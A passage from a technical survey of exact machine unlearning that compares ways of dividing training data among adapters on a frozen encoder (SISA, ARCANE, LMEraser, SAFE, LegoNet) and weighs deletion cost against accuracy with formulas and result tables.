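Tavory and colleagues add nonlinearity in another way, by sorting the encodings into bins and storing, for each bin, sums of a small base model's errors. The version that deletes a record's label but keeps its input beat the ridge head by 0.4 points on AG News and 1.6 on SST-2, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The version that deletes the whole record reached 84.6% on AG News, about 5 points below ridge. This version has to learn its bins and base model from a set-aside 0.5% of the records, and deleting any of those means rebuilding everything.

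Squared error works poorly when some classes are rare, because the common classes dominate the sums and the head may give rare ones low scores everywhere. Weighting the rare classes more heavily helps, but if the weights depend on how many records each class has, every deletion changes them slightly. The developer can keep separate sums for each class and reweight them before solving, which requires storing one $d \times d$ matrix per class.

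Local adapters may still be more accurate than any of these, but they don't have to be trained by gradient descent. Each LegoNet adapter could be a ridge head with its own $S_j$ and $G_j$. A deletion would subtract the record's contribution from $k$ pairs of sums and solve $k$ small systems, with no training epochs. For 100 adapters and encodings of 512 numbers, the matrices would take up about 210 MB. Retraining took Yu and colleagues 311 seconds per deletion with the same number of adapters.

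None of these remedies helps when the encoding has lost the relevant detail, as it had for the aircraft, because random features and local ridge heads start from the same averaged vector as a linear head. If a better encoder isn't available, the developer needs something like InCA, which has no closed-form solution and has to be retrained after a deletion on the remaining data it learned from. The computation this takes depends on how the data are divided.

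## Dividing the data among the adapters

Deleting a record from an adapter like InCA requires retraining the adapter on the rest of its data, so a developer can reduce the compute each deletion takes by giving each adapter only part of the data. If the $N$ training records are split at random into $s$ shards, as in SISA, a deletion requires retraining one adapter on about $N/s$ records.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that dividing the data into random shards lowers accuracy on complex tasks because each shard has few examples of each class. Other division rules also keep the shards small but try to group records that are more useful together.

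### One model per class

*ARCANE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate model for each class, using only that class's images. Each model learns to map those images close to a single reference point. A new image goes through all the models and is assigned to the class whose model maps it closest to the reference point. Deleting a record means retraining only the model for its class, on about $N/c$ records if there are $c$ classes of equal size. The developer can delete a whole class by dropping its model, without retraining anything. If the data were split into random shards instead, deleting a class would mean retraining nearly every model.

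The experiments trained complete networks rather than heads on a frozen encoder. The ImageNet subset has 30 classes with 1,300 training images each, and MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Method | Parts | Accuracy | Time for one deletion, against full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One network | 1 | 96.13% | 1 |
| MNIST | SISA | 50 | 93.32% | 1/73 |
| MNIST | ARCANE | 10 | 94.65% | 1/29 |
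| MNIST | ARCANE, a tenth of the records | 10 | 93.69% | 1/2,891 |
| ImageNet subset | One network | 1 | 89.70% | 1 |
| ImageNet subset | SISA | 10 | 82.04% | 1/15 |
| ImageNet subset | ARCANE | 30 | 85.36% | 1/68 |
| ImageNet subset | ARCANE, 60% of the records | 30 | 82.70% | 1/204 |

The times don't show that division by class is faster, because ARCANE and SISA use different numbers of parts. ARCANE is faster on the ImageNet subset, where it has three times as many parts as SISA. On MNIST, where it has a fifth as many, it is slower unless it also discards data. The accuracy on the ImageNet subset is better evidence for ARCANE, which scores 3.3 points higher than SISA even though its parts are a third of the size.

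The very large speed-up on MNIST comes from training on only the most informative tenth of the records. Nine in ten deletions then need no retraining, because no model trained on the record, and the rest need a tenth of the usual retraining. The average amount of retraining therefore falls a hundredfold, which matches the change from 1/29 to 1/2,891. Exact deletion requires rerunning the selection whenever someone withdraws a selected record, because a selection made without that record would probably have included a substitute.

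When the data are divided by class, where a record goes doesn't depend on anyone else's data. But the task fixes the number of parts, so a two-class problem has only two. Each model is also trained without counterexamples, so it can't learn which details distinguish its class from a similar one. On a frozen encoder, the simplest model of this kind is a class average, which Dukler and colleagues use as their stand-in for ARCANE. Its poor accuracy on Stanford Cars shows how much the lack of counterexamples can matter.

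### Clusters of similar records

LMEraser divides the data by similarity. Xu and colleagues encode a random sample of the private records and repeatedly merge the closest clusters until the remaining ones are further apart than a chosen threshold. Every other record joins the cluster with the nearest centre. They then train a separate head and prompt for each cluster. The prompt is a frame of adjustable pixels, 30 pixels wide, around each image. For a new input, LMEraser predicts with only the nearest cluster's prompt and head, whereas LegoNet averages the adapters with the $k$ nearest keys.

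A deletion normally means retraining one prompt and one head. On CIFAR-100, which formed 347 clusters, this took 12.45 seconds on average, compared with 4,048 seconds to train a single prompt on all the data. SVHN formed only 30 clusters, and a deletion took 213.81 seconds. Twelve seconds is still slow for a cluster of about 144 images, because the prompt changes the image, so the encoder has to run each time an image is used in training.

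Some deletions require much more. If the record was in the sample that formed the clusters, the clustering has to run again, and every cluster whose membership changes needs retraining. Xu and colleagues mention a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, which is 2% of the training set. Suppose the new clustering changes everything. The expected share of the data to revisit is then

$$0.98 \times \frac{1}{347} + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 2.3\%,$$

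about eight times the 0.29% for an ordinary deletion with clusters of equal size. This is a worst case, since many clusters might survive unchanged, but the rare deletions could easily account for most of the computation. As with LegoNet's keys, using external data would avoid the problem.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the data at random, with everything else the same. Deletions took about as long, but accuracy was worse on tasks with many classes. Even with clustering, accuracy falls as the number of clusters grows. LMEraser's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.75% to 69.53% after the researchers deleted half the data.

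Clustering also helps when one person owns many similar records, because it tends to keep them together, so that deleting them affects only one model. *MobText-SISA*, which applies SISA to GPS trips and their attached notes, clusters similar trips for this reason. If the records include the owner's name, grouping them by owner is a more reliable way to limit deletions to one model.

### SAFE and the shard graph

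All the rules so far give each record to one adapter. SAFE also lets an adapter use other shards, and a graph records which ones.

1. Divide the data into small shards and treat each as a node in a graph. An arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's adapter also trains on B's data.
2. Split the shards further, so that each node holds examples of only one class. Its adapter then answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photo shows a particular model of car. The node's own images are the positive examples, and the negative examples come from the nodes it points to.
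3. Arrange the nodes in separate cliques. In a clique, every node points to every other, and no arrows lead outside.
4. Train the adapters on a frozen encoder. They are Open-InCA adapters, which share a fixed attention layer.
5. For a new input, average the scores that each class gets from its adapters, blend in a score from the class averages, and choose the class with the highest result.

To delete a record, the developer retrains the adapter of the node that contains the record and the adapters of all nodes that point to that node. The amount of retraining therefore depends on the pattern of arrows as well as their number.

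Suppose each adapter trains on $d$ shards of $|S|$ records, its own and $d - 1$ others chosen at random. Every arrow that leaves one shard arrives at another, so on average $d - 1$ other adapters use any given shard. Deleting a record from it means retraining those adapters and the shard's own, $d$ in all. They have the affected shard in common, but each also has $d - 1$ further shards, and with many shards in total these rarely coincide. The number of records to revisit is about

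$$\big(1 + d(d - 1)\big)\,|S|,$$

which grows with $d^2$. In a clique of $d$ shards, a deletion also affects $d$ adapters, but they all train on the same $d$ shards. The number of records is only

$$d\,|S|.$$

For example, with 50,000 records in 1,000 shards of 50, if each adapter uses four shards, a deletion means revisiting about 650 records with random arrows and 200 with cliques. If each adapter uses eight, it means revisiting about 2,850 and 400. Doubling $d$ here more than quadruples the number of records revisited with random arrows and doubles the number with cliques.

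These formulas count each record once, even if several adapters train on it. This is reasonable for SAFE, because its adapters share the attention layer and most of the computation for each image. For separate linear heads, the amount of computation grows with $d^2$ in both arrangements, as it did with $k^2$ in LegoNet.

When the cliques are separate, the graph divides the data into disjoint parts, one per clique. Unlike random sharding, SAFE groups examples by class. It first divides the data into $n_c$ coarse parts that each contain every class, then divides the classes in each coarse part among $n_f$ cliques. This gives $n = n_c n_f$ parts, called "shards" in the results below. Dukler and colleagues reason that examples of the same or related classes are more useful together, but in their experiments they assigned classes to cliques at random.

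Stanford Cars shows why this helps. It has 8,144 training images of 196 kinds of car, about 42 per kind. If the data are split randomly into 256 shards, each has about 32 images, mostly single examples of some 29 kinds. SAFE used eight coarse parts with 32 cliques each, so a clique also has about 32 images, but they show only about six kinds of car, with five images of each. An adapter can learn something about a kind of car from five images of it and 27 of others, but very little from a single image.

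### What SAFE gains over random shards

Small parts still make for weak adapters, so SAFE blends their score with the class averages. The weight on the averages is

$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d|S|}{100}\right),$$

where $d|S|$ is the number of records in a clique. On Stanford Cars, the class averages get 28% of the weight with 64 shards and 73% with 256. With eight shards their weight is practically zero.

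Dukler and colleagues tested the design on seven image datasets. Their version of SISA uses the same frozen encoder and kind of adapter as SAFE, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing the data and of blending, not of freezing the encoder. They also added the class averages to random shards.

| | Unsplit | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets: SAFE | 85.0% | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |
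| Seven datasets: random shards with class averages | 85.0% | 81.4% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| Seven datasets: random shards | 85.0% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| Stanford Cars: SAFE | 75.7% | 62.1% | 47.4% | 36.2% |
| Stanford Cars: random shards | 75.7% | 55.8% | 17.1% | 7.0% |

With 64 shards, SAFE is 10.9 points ahead of random shards, and the class averages explain little of that lead, since adding them to random shards gains only 0.8 points. With 256 shards, the lead is 14.3 points, and adding the class averages to random shards recovers 10.5 of them. But removing the class averages from SAFE lowers its accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.5 points when there are many shards, so the division alone also recovers most of the loss. The two effects overlap, and the division therefore contributes more than the remaining 3.8 points.

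The comparison slightly favours SAFE because Dukler and colleagues tried several graphs for each shard count and reported the best result, while random sharding has no graph to choose.

A more serious problem is that SAFE with 256 shards scores only 0.6 points higher than the class averages alone, which score 77.0% across the seven datasets. SAFE also has to retrain adapters after a deletion, while the averages need one subtraction. The whole advantage comes from CIFAR-100, where SAFE scores 80.9% and the averages 71.2%. Over the other six datasets, the averages are ahead by 0.9 points, and on Stanford Cars they score 41.0% to SAFE's 36.2%. A developer who needs shards this small should try class averages, or a ridge head, before building a graph.

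Training helps more when there are fewer shards. On Stanford Cars, SAFE with eight shards scores 21 points higher than the class averages, though still 13.6 points below the unsplit system. On Caltech-256, which suits the encoder much better, the score drops by only one point even with 256 shards.

Another version of SAFE retrains less often by using differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. Each adapter trains normally on its own images and adds noise only for its neighbours' images, so a deletion doesn't require retraining the neighbours until a privacy budget runs out. On Stanford Cars, a version that could handle eight deletion requests within its budget scored 51.0%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary SAFE with eight shards. The deletions are approximate, and the experiments allowed a budget of up to $\varepsilon = 30$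 and $\zeta = 1$ in the earlier notation for $(\varepsilon, \zeta)$-unlearning. Any two models satisfy the condition when $\zeta = 1$, because no probability is greater than 1, so the deletion guarantee is empty at the end of that budget.

### What splitting does to small classes

Average accuracy can hide a much larger loss in rare classes. If a class has 50 examples divided randomly among 64 shards, the chance that a given shard has none of them is $(63/64)^{50}$, or about 45%, so around 29 of the 64 adapters are trained on no examples of the class. If the system takes a majority vote, none of those 29 will vote for it. Most of the others have been trained on only one or two examples.

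Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, conclude that unlearning with SISA harms performance on minority classes. *FairSISA* studied the trade-off between performance and fairness when SISA is applied to language models. According to the survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), *FairSISA* found that SISA can reduce fairness, and it compensates by correcting the ensemble's outputs after training.

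The evidence is mixed. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found no significant effect on fairness when SISA models were first trained. But fairness between groups of people differs from accuracy on rare classes, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Most unlearning research assumes that deletion requests are spread evenly over the data. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies requests that come mainly from one group, and finds that accuracy can fall for that group. A small class has few examples to lose. Yan and colleagues argue that dividing the data by class handles concentrated deletions better, because losing many records of one class weakens only that class's model, while random shards become unbalanced.

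One remedy is to divide each class evenly among the shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) does this to prevent bias in individual shards. The benefit is limited because a class with 50 examples will still be missing from at least 14 of 64 shards. Removing a whole class also requires more retraining. The paper describes retraining only the one shard that contains the class, but if the classes are balanced, every shard contains it.

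Dividing rare classes into fewer parts than common ones works better. SAFE's yes-or-no adapters make this easy because each class can have its own number of adapters. A class with 50 examples could have a single adapter that trains on all of them, plus negative examples from one clique. Retraining this adapter after a deletion takes little work because the class is small.

### Separating the records most likely to go

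Some records are more likely to be withdrawn than others. For example, a supplier's licence may be about to expire, or users in one country may make most of the deletion requests. If the developer can predict which records these are, putting them in smaller shards reduces the average amount of retraining per deletion.

Suppose a share $\rho$ of the records attracts a share $q$ of the deletion requests. The developer gives these records $s_1$ shards and the rest $s_2$. One deletion then means revisiting an average of

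$$\frac{q\rho N}{s_1} + \frac{(1-q)(1-\rho)N}{s_2}$$

records. For a fixed total number of shards, this is smallest when

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} = \sqrt{\frac{q\rho}{(1-q)(1-\rho)}}.$$

If 10% of the records account for 90% of the deletion requests, the ratio is 1. With 50,000 records and 20 shards, the risky 5,000 form ten shards of 500 each, and the other 45,000 form ten shards of 4,500 each. The average deletion revisits $0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 4{,}500 = 900$ records. With equal random shards, it would revisit 2,500.

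The drawback is that the risky records now train the weakest adapters. If those records come mostly from one group of people, that group may get worse predictions, for the same reason that rare classes do. Yan and colleagues instead leave the parts as they are and train on the risky records last within each part, so that a deletion usually restarts from a late checkpoint.

If some data are very unlikely to be withdrawn, such as synthetic images or carefully vetted records, SAFE can train every adapter on them. This gives each adapter more training data, and deleting other data requires no extra retraining. But if any of these shared data must be deleted, every adapter needs retraining.

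Dividing by source involves a similar choice. Dukler and colleagues combined clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings of the same 126 kinds of object, with 6,300 training images from each source and 64 shards in total. SAFE's accuracy was 73.41% when each source had its own shards and 76.11% when the cliques mixed sources. Keeping the sources apart lowers accuracy by 2.7 points but lets a developer drop one of them without retraining anything else. With mixed cliques, dropping a source would mean retraining most of the system.

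### Choosing the number of shards

The budget for retraining sets a minimum number of shards, and the accuracy the system needs sets a maximum. To find the minimum, time the retraining of one adapter at two different shard sizes. A straight line through the two times gives a fixed overhead $a$ and a time per record $b$. If a deletion may take at most $B$ seconds, then

$$a + \frac{bN}{s} \le B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \frac{bN}{B - a}.$$

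If the overhead alone exceeds the budget, no number of shards is enough, and the developer has to speed up the software first. With 50,000 records, an overhead of 5 seconds, 0.01 seconds per record and a budget of 15 seconds, the minimum is 50 shards.

If requests arrive in batches of $K$, the expected number of records in all the affected shards, $N\big(1 - (1 - 1/s)^K\big)$, replaces $N/s$. Handling ten requests together within the same 15 seconds would require nearly 500 shards, even if the overhead occurs only once. Allowing more time for a batch is usually more sensible.

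Developers can find the maximum by training the system with several shard counts and measuring the accuracy of each on the same test set. This takes little time with stored encodings; Dukler and colleagues trained hundreds of shards in under ten minutes on one GPU. Developers can set one minimum for overall accuracy and another for accuracy on the rarest class that matters. It also makes sense to repeat the test after removing as many records as people are likely to withdraw before the next full retraining, because withdrawals shrink the shards.

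If the minimum number of shards is below the maximum, the minimum is the better choice, because more shards would reduce accuracy to save more time than the budget requires. On CIFAR-100 with 64 shards, SAFE scores 82.2% and random shards score 80.7%. With a minimum of 50 shards and an accuracy floor of 82%, SAFE is therefore a reliable choice, and random shards probably fall short.

On Stanford Cars, the same timings require at least nine shards. SAFE scores 62.1% with eight, below a 70% floor, and random shards do worse. Even with four shards, SAFE scores only 68.5%. In a case like this, dividing the data differently is unlikely to raise the score enough. The developer needs a better-matched encoder or a longer time limit for deletions.

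## How averaging several adapters wins back accuracy

Short training lists reduce the retraining needed for each deletion, but they also make each adapter less reliable. LegoNet compensates by averaging the predictions of the $k$ adapters nearest to each input. This can raise accuracy because the errors of separately trained adapters partly cancel and the overlap between lists gives each adapter more data. Selecting adapters by distance can also help by letting the model form class boundaries that no single linear head can.

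### How errors cancel

Suppose $k$ adapters give scores $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the same class, the right score is $y$, and the mean of the scores is $\bar a$. Then

$$(\bar a - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(a_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(a_j - \bar a)^2.$$

The squared error of the adapters' average score equals their average squared error minus the variance of their scores, so averaging doesn't help when all the adapters give the same score. If the right score is 1 and two adapters give 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors average 0.13 and the variance is 0.04. Their mean score, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09.

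Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove similar formulas for many losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Accuracy has no such formula, and the effect of disagreement on it depends on the labels. If most adapters favour the wrong class, averaging can give the wrong answer even when one adapter is right. The researchers also advise against maximising disagreement for its own sake, since it must be balanced against the quality of the individual models.

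Varying the random starting weights creates little disagreement between linear heads. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) suggests that heads sharing one frozen encoder probably converge to similar solutions if they differ only in their starting weights. With a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, the loss has only one minimum, so averaging ten heads fully trained on the same data gives the same predictions as using one. LegoNet's adapters differ because they train on different data.

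If each adapter's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two adapters have correlation $\rho$, the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between the adapters' errors is $\rho = 0.5$, averaging two adapters reduces the variance to 75% of its original value, five to 60% and ten to 55%, and no number of adapters gets it below 50%. Neighbouring LegoNet adapters share many training images, so their errors are probably well correlated. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the adapters share, such as those caused by a detail the encoder discarded.

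### Averaging every head gives one head

Let $f$ be an encoding and $W_j$ the weights of linear head $j$, so that its raw scores are $W_j^\top f$. Averaging the scores of $s$ heads gives

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} W_j^\top f = \left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} W_j\right)^{\!\top} f = \bar W^\top f.$$

Averaging several linear heads gives a single linear head whose weights are the average of theirs. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) trains several heads together and uses this property to get an ordinary linear model.

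FixSISA trains heads on random shards over one frozen encoder. If it averages their raw scores, the combination can't represent anything that a single head couldn't. Averaging probabilities or taking a majority vote adds a nonlinear step that can bend the decision boundary, but this makes little difference when the heads are similar.

Averaging heads trained on random splits can at best roughly match a single head trained on all the data. Each of the $s$ heads trains on $N/s$ records, so its weights have about $s$ times the variance of the single head's, and averaging divides that variance by $s$. Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, prove that the two effects cancel when each shard has far more records than the model has weights. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias that can come from fitting a small sample, which is very nearly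 $s$ times larger than in a single fit to all the data.

The balance fails when the shards are small. For least-squares heads on encodings of $d$ numbers, let $q = ds/N$ be the number of weights per class divided by the number of records in a shard. Rosenblatt and Nadler's results imply that splitting multiplies the expected squared error of the weights by

$$\frac{1 - q/s}{1 - q}.$$

For 50,000 images and encodings of 512 numbers, this factor is 1.10 with 10 shards, 1.24 with 20 and 2.03 with 50. With 100 shards, the formula no longer applies because each shard has only 500 images for 512 weights per class. The formula is only a guide, since it assumes normally distributed encodings and a truly linear relationship. In Rosenblatt and Nadler's simulations, nonlinear models such as logistic regression lost considerably more than linear ones.

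Letting random lists overlap doesn't change the conclusion much. According to *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* (2024), in the limit of large datasets, a very large ensemble of ridge heads trained on random subsamples has the same expected error as one ridge head trained on all the data with a stronger penalty. This suggests that a developer could get most of the ensemble's benefit by raising $\gamma$ in a single head.

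### What selection by distance adds

LegoNet activates different adapters in different regions of the encoding space, so the whole model is piecewise linear, with jumps at the borders.

Suppose four photos have the one-dimensional encodings −3, −1, 1 and 3. The outer two show cats (label +1) and the inner two show dogs (label −1). A single linear head can't separate them, because a straight line crosses zero only once. If we place two adapters at −2 and 2 and train each on the two photos nearest it, the left adapter learns the score $-x - 2$ and the right one learns $x - 2$. Averaging both for every input gives −2 everywhere, so the model classifies every photo as a dog. Using only the nearer adapter gives $|x| - 2$, which classifies all four correctly.

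Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, measured how much this kind of local fitting improves accuracy on real images. A single linear head trained on CLIP encodings of ImageNet reached 78.33% accuracy. Fine-tuning the head separately for each test image, using only the training images nearest to it, raised accuracy to 79.39%. When ten of these local heads were each applied to the whole test set, their mean accuracy was only 77.04%, so the improvement is limited to images near those each head was fine-tuned on.

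Neighbourhoods of intermediate size worked best, because fitting to too few images was noisy and larger neighbourhoods included irrelevant ones. The ratio $n/k$ controls the same trade-off in LegoNet. The gain also shrank when Hübotter and colleagues put larger networks on top of the encodings, since those networks could already draw more complicated boundaries.

LegoNet may gain less from selection, because its adapters start from random weights rather than from a head trained on all the data. Starting them from such a head would break their isolation. A developer could instead keep one ridge head and the stored encodings, and fit a local head only when an input arrives. Deleting a record would then mean updating the ridge head and removing one encoding, with no adapters to retrain. But every prediction would need a neighbour search and a short training run.

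### LegoNet's results for different n and k

Yu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of $n$ and $k$. In the table, "visits" means sample visits per epoch for one deletion, which is $k^2N/n$ if the lists have equal length.

| $n$ | $k$ | Images per adapter | Visits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 87.90% | 67.14% |
| 20 | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 88.84% | 69.69% |
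| 50 | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 89.94% | 72.31% |
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 90.11% | 72.44% |
| 20 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 87.46% | 64.85% |
| 100 | 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 89.72% | 71.64% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 90.08% | 72.08% |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86.40% | 63.44% |
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 87.66% | 66.96% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 89.53% | 71.10% |
| 100 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 84.85% | 61.82% |
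| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 89.45% | 70.64% |

With 5,000 images per adapter, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 10$ raises accuracy by 2.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.30 on CIFAR-100. The lists stay the same length, so longer lists can't explain the gain. Yu and colleagues attribute it to averaging more adapters, and the diminishing returns fit that explanation. If the removable error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, $k = 5$ should give 89% of the gain from $k = 10$. It gave 92% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100. However, $n$ also rises from 10 to 100, which gives the model many more linear pieces, so selection may account for some of the gain.

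Averaging also greatly reduces the accuracy lost by using short lists. With one adapter per input, cutting the lists from 5,000 images to 500 lowers accuracy by 3.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.32 on CIFAR-100. With ten adapters, the same cut lowers it by only 0.66 and 1.80 points. This is consistent with the variance argument, since a short list mainly makes an adapter's errors more random.

The short lists still cause overfitting. On CIFAR-100, LegoNet with 1,000 adapters classifies 93.59% of its training images correctly but only 70.64% of the test images, a gap of 23 points. With 100 adapters the gap is 15 points.

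To test selection by similarity on its own, Yu and colleagues compared LegoNet at $k = 1$ with FixSISA, using the same average number of images per head. On CIFAR-10, LegoNet's accuracy was 0.4 points lower with ten parts and 0.5 to 1.2 points higher with more. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.6 to 2.6 points lower in every comparison. They consider the two methods about equal and take this as support for selection, because LegoNet uses one adapter per input and FixSISA uses all of them. But an average of linear heads is itself one linear head, so using only one adapter is less of an advantage than it seems.

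Selection works better when combined with averaging. FixSISA with ten shards needs 5,000 visits per deletion and scores 88.32% on CIFAR-10 and 69.39% on CIFAR-100. LegoNet with 1,000 adapters and $k = 10$ needs the same number of visits and scores 1.1 and 1.3 points higher, respectively.

### How much of the loss comes back

The fully fine-tuned ResNet-34 reaches 95.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.98% on CIFAR-100. With 5,000 images per adapter, raising $k$ from 1 to 10 narrows LegoNet's gap to that model from 8.1 to 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 (27% of the gap) and from 13.8 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-100 (38%). With 500 images per adapter, averaging closes 41% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100, so more than half of the gap remains in every case.

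The main text of the LegoNet paper doesn't give a result for a single head trained on all the data, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from freezing the encoder and how much from splitting the data.

FixSISA's accuracy is a rough lower estimate of what a single linear head would score. With ten shards, FixSISA is close to a single head that draws on all the training images, but with noisier weights. A well-tuned single head would probably score somewhat higher, so LegoNet's lead over it would be smaller than its lead over FixSISA, which is 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100, and might not exist.

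Results for other encoders also suggest that the lead is small. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) took 16 frozen networks and trained one logistic-regression head for each on all the data. ResNet-34 wasn't among them, but its ImageNet accuracy of about 73% is close to that of the first three networks here.

| Frozen encoder, one head | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
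|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 72.4% | 88.2% | 70.9% |
| Inception v1 | 73.6% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| NASNet-A Mobile | 73.6% | 91.3% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 91.8% | 76.0% |

LegoNet's best scores, 90.11% and 72.44%, are in the middle of the range for the first three encoders. A single head on ResNet-34 could plausibly be two points worse than LegoNet or one point better. The comparison is loose because those three encoders output at least 1,024 numbers per image, while ResNet-34 outputs 512. Kornblith and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy predicts a frozen encoder's accuracy very well among networks they trained similarly (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly among publicly released ones (0.37).

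Dukler and colleagues compared averaged adapters with a single adapter trained on all the data, a comparison missing from LegoNet, though they used attention-based adapters and random shards. Averaging adapters from eight shards beat the single adapter on two of seven datasets, CIFAR-100 (84.0% against 83.1%) and Stanford Dogs (89.2% against 87.9%). It did worse on the other five, and with 64 shards it did worse on all seven. Averaging can therefore more than make up for the accuracy lost by splitting the data, at least when the shards are large. With eight shards, each shard has about 62 images per class in CIFAR-100, compared with about five in Stanford Cars, where splitting did far more damage.

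The missing LegoNet experiment would need little computation. Using the same stored ResNet-34 encodings, a developer could train:

1. one linear head on all 50,000 images;
2. 100 heads on random overlapping lists of 5,000 images each, averaging all 100 for every input;
3. LegoNet with $n = 100$ and $k = 10$.

If LegoNet matches the single head's accuracy, its ensemble has recovered only the loss from splitting. If LegoNet is more accurate than the single head, the ensemble has also recovered part of the loss from freezing. The random lists show how much averaging and overlap achieve without selection by similarity. LegoNet needs several runs with different keys, because a difference of half a point could be due to chance.

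### Choosing n and k for an accuracy target

Each adapter added to the average must also be retrained at each deletion, and the visits grow with $k^2$. With 100 adapters, increasing $k$ from 5 to 10 doubles the number of adapters to retrain and raises the visits from 12,500 to 50,000. Accuracy rises by only 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on CIFAR-100.

A developer should train the single head first. If it meets the accuracy target, a ridge-regression version of it can delete records by subtraction, and LegoNet is unnecessary. If it doesn't, only settings with $n > k^2$ require fewer visits than retraining that head.

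Suppose the target is 71% on CIFAR-100. Five of the twelve tested settings reach it, and two of these need far fewer visits than the rest:

| Setting | Accuracy | Adapters to retrain | Visits | Storage for all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 500$, $k = 10$ | 71.10% | 10 | 10,000 | 102 MB |
| $n = 100$, $k = 5$ | 71.64% | 5 | 12,500 | 20 MB |

The setting with 100 adapters is the better choice. It needs slightly more visits but half as many training runs, which matters because start-up work probably took up much of the time in LegoNet's measured deletions. It also clears the target by a safer margin. The standard error here is about 0.45 points, so a score of 71.10% is hardly distinguishable from one just below the target.

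For a different limit on visits, $V$, each value of $k$ requires

$$n = \frac{k^2 N}{V}$$

adapters. If the limit is 5,000 visits, $k = 1$ means 10 adapters and $k = 10$ means 1,000. The accuracies are 67.14% and 70.64%, so under a tight limit it is better to average many small adapters than to rely on one large one. With 25,000 visits the advantage disappears: $k = 5$ with 50 adapters scores 72.31%, and $k = 10$ with 200 scores 72.08%.

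None of the twelve settings would meet a target of 75%. Going from $k = 5$ to $k = 10$ adds less than a point, so $k = 20$ is unlikely to add the remaining 2.6 points. The developer would need a better encoder, such as ResNet-50.

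## What continual learning has found about multiple adapters

Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of tasks without losing what it learned on earlier ones. Researchers in this field have compared several adapters with a single adapter on the same frozen encoder, a comparison missing from LegoNet. In most of their tests, each task brings new classes, data from earlier tasks are no longer available, and the finished model must classify each input among the classes from all tasks.

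### Why the field isolates parameters

Training a network on a new task adjusts its weights to suit only the new data, so its accuracy on earlier tasks drops sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and fine-tuned a whole vision transformer on each in turn. The transformer's final accuracy over all 100 classes was 20.2%. Training a single adapter in the same way gave 49.3%, and classifying with class averages from the frozen encoder gave 81.3%.

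Forgetting of this kind doesn't count as deletion. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) point out in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* that it happens gradually, while a user may want the data removed at once. They also say that nobody should be able to recover anything about the data once it has been removed.

Continual learning methods usually prevent forgetting by training new weights for each task and freezing the old ones. New data then can't change old modules, which is all that continual learning requires. Old data may still influence new modules, and researchers usually welcome this because earlier tasks can make a new one easier to learn. Exact deletion also requires that old data not influence new modules. If a record from the first task influenced the adapter for the fifth, deleting the record means retraining both adapters.

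### Choosing a module for each input

A model with separate modules needs a way to select which of them to use for a new input. *Expert Gate* (2016) trains an expert network for each task, along with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder should be best at reconstructing data like its training data, so the system sends a new image to the expert whose autoencoder reconstructs it with the smallest error. Both networks learn from the task's data, so deleting a task means deleting both.

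*K-Adapter* (2020) keeps the language model RoBERTa fixed and independently trains an adapter for each kind of knowledge. One adapter learns facts by classifying relations, and another learns grammar by predicting how the words in a sentence depend on each other. The adapters read the model's intermediate layers from outside, much as InCA does. Yu and colleagues cite both designs in the LegoNet paper.

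*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced L2P, whose selection rule is closer to LegoNet's. L2P keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key, and uses those whose keys are most similar to the frozen encoder's encoding of the input, so similar inputs tend to share prompts. But L2P trains its keys, and *CODA-Prompt* (2022) explains that this pulls each key towards the encodings that match it, much like clustering. Each record therefore moves some keys slightly and can change which prompts later records train. LegoNet avoids this because its keys are fixed.

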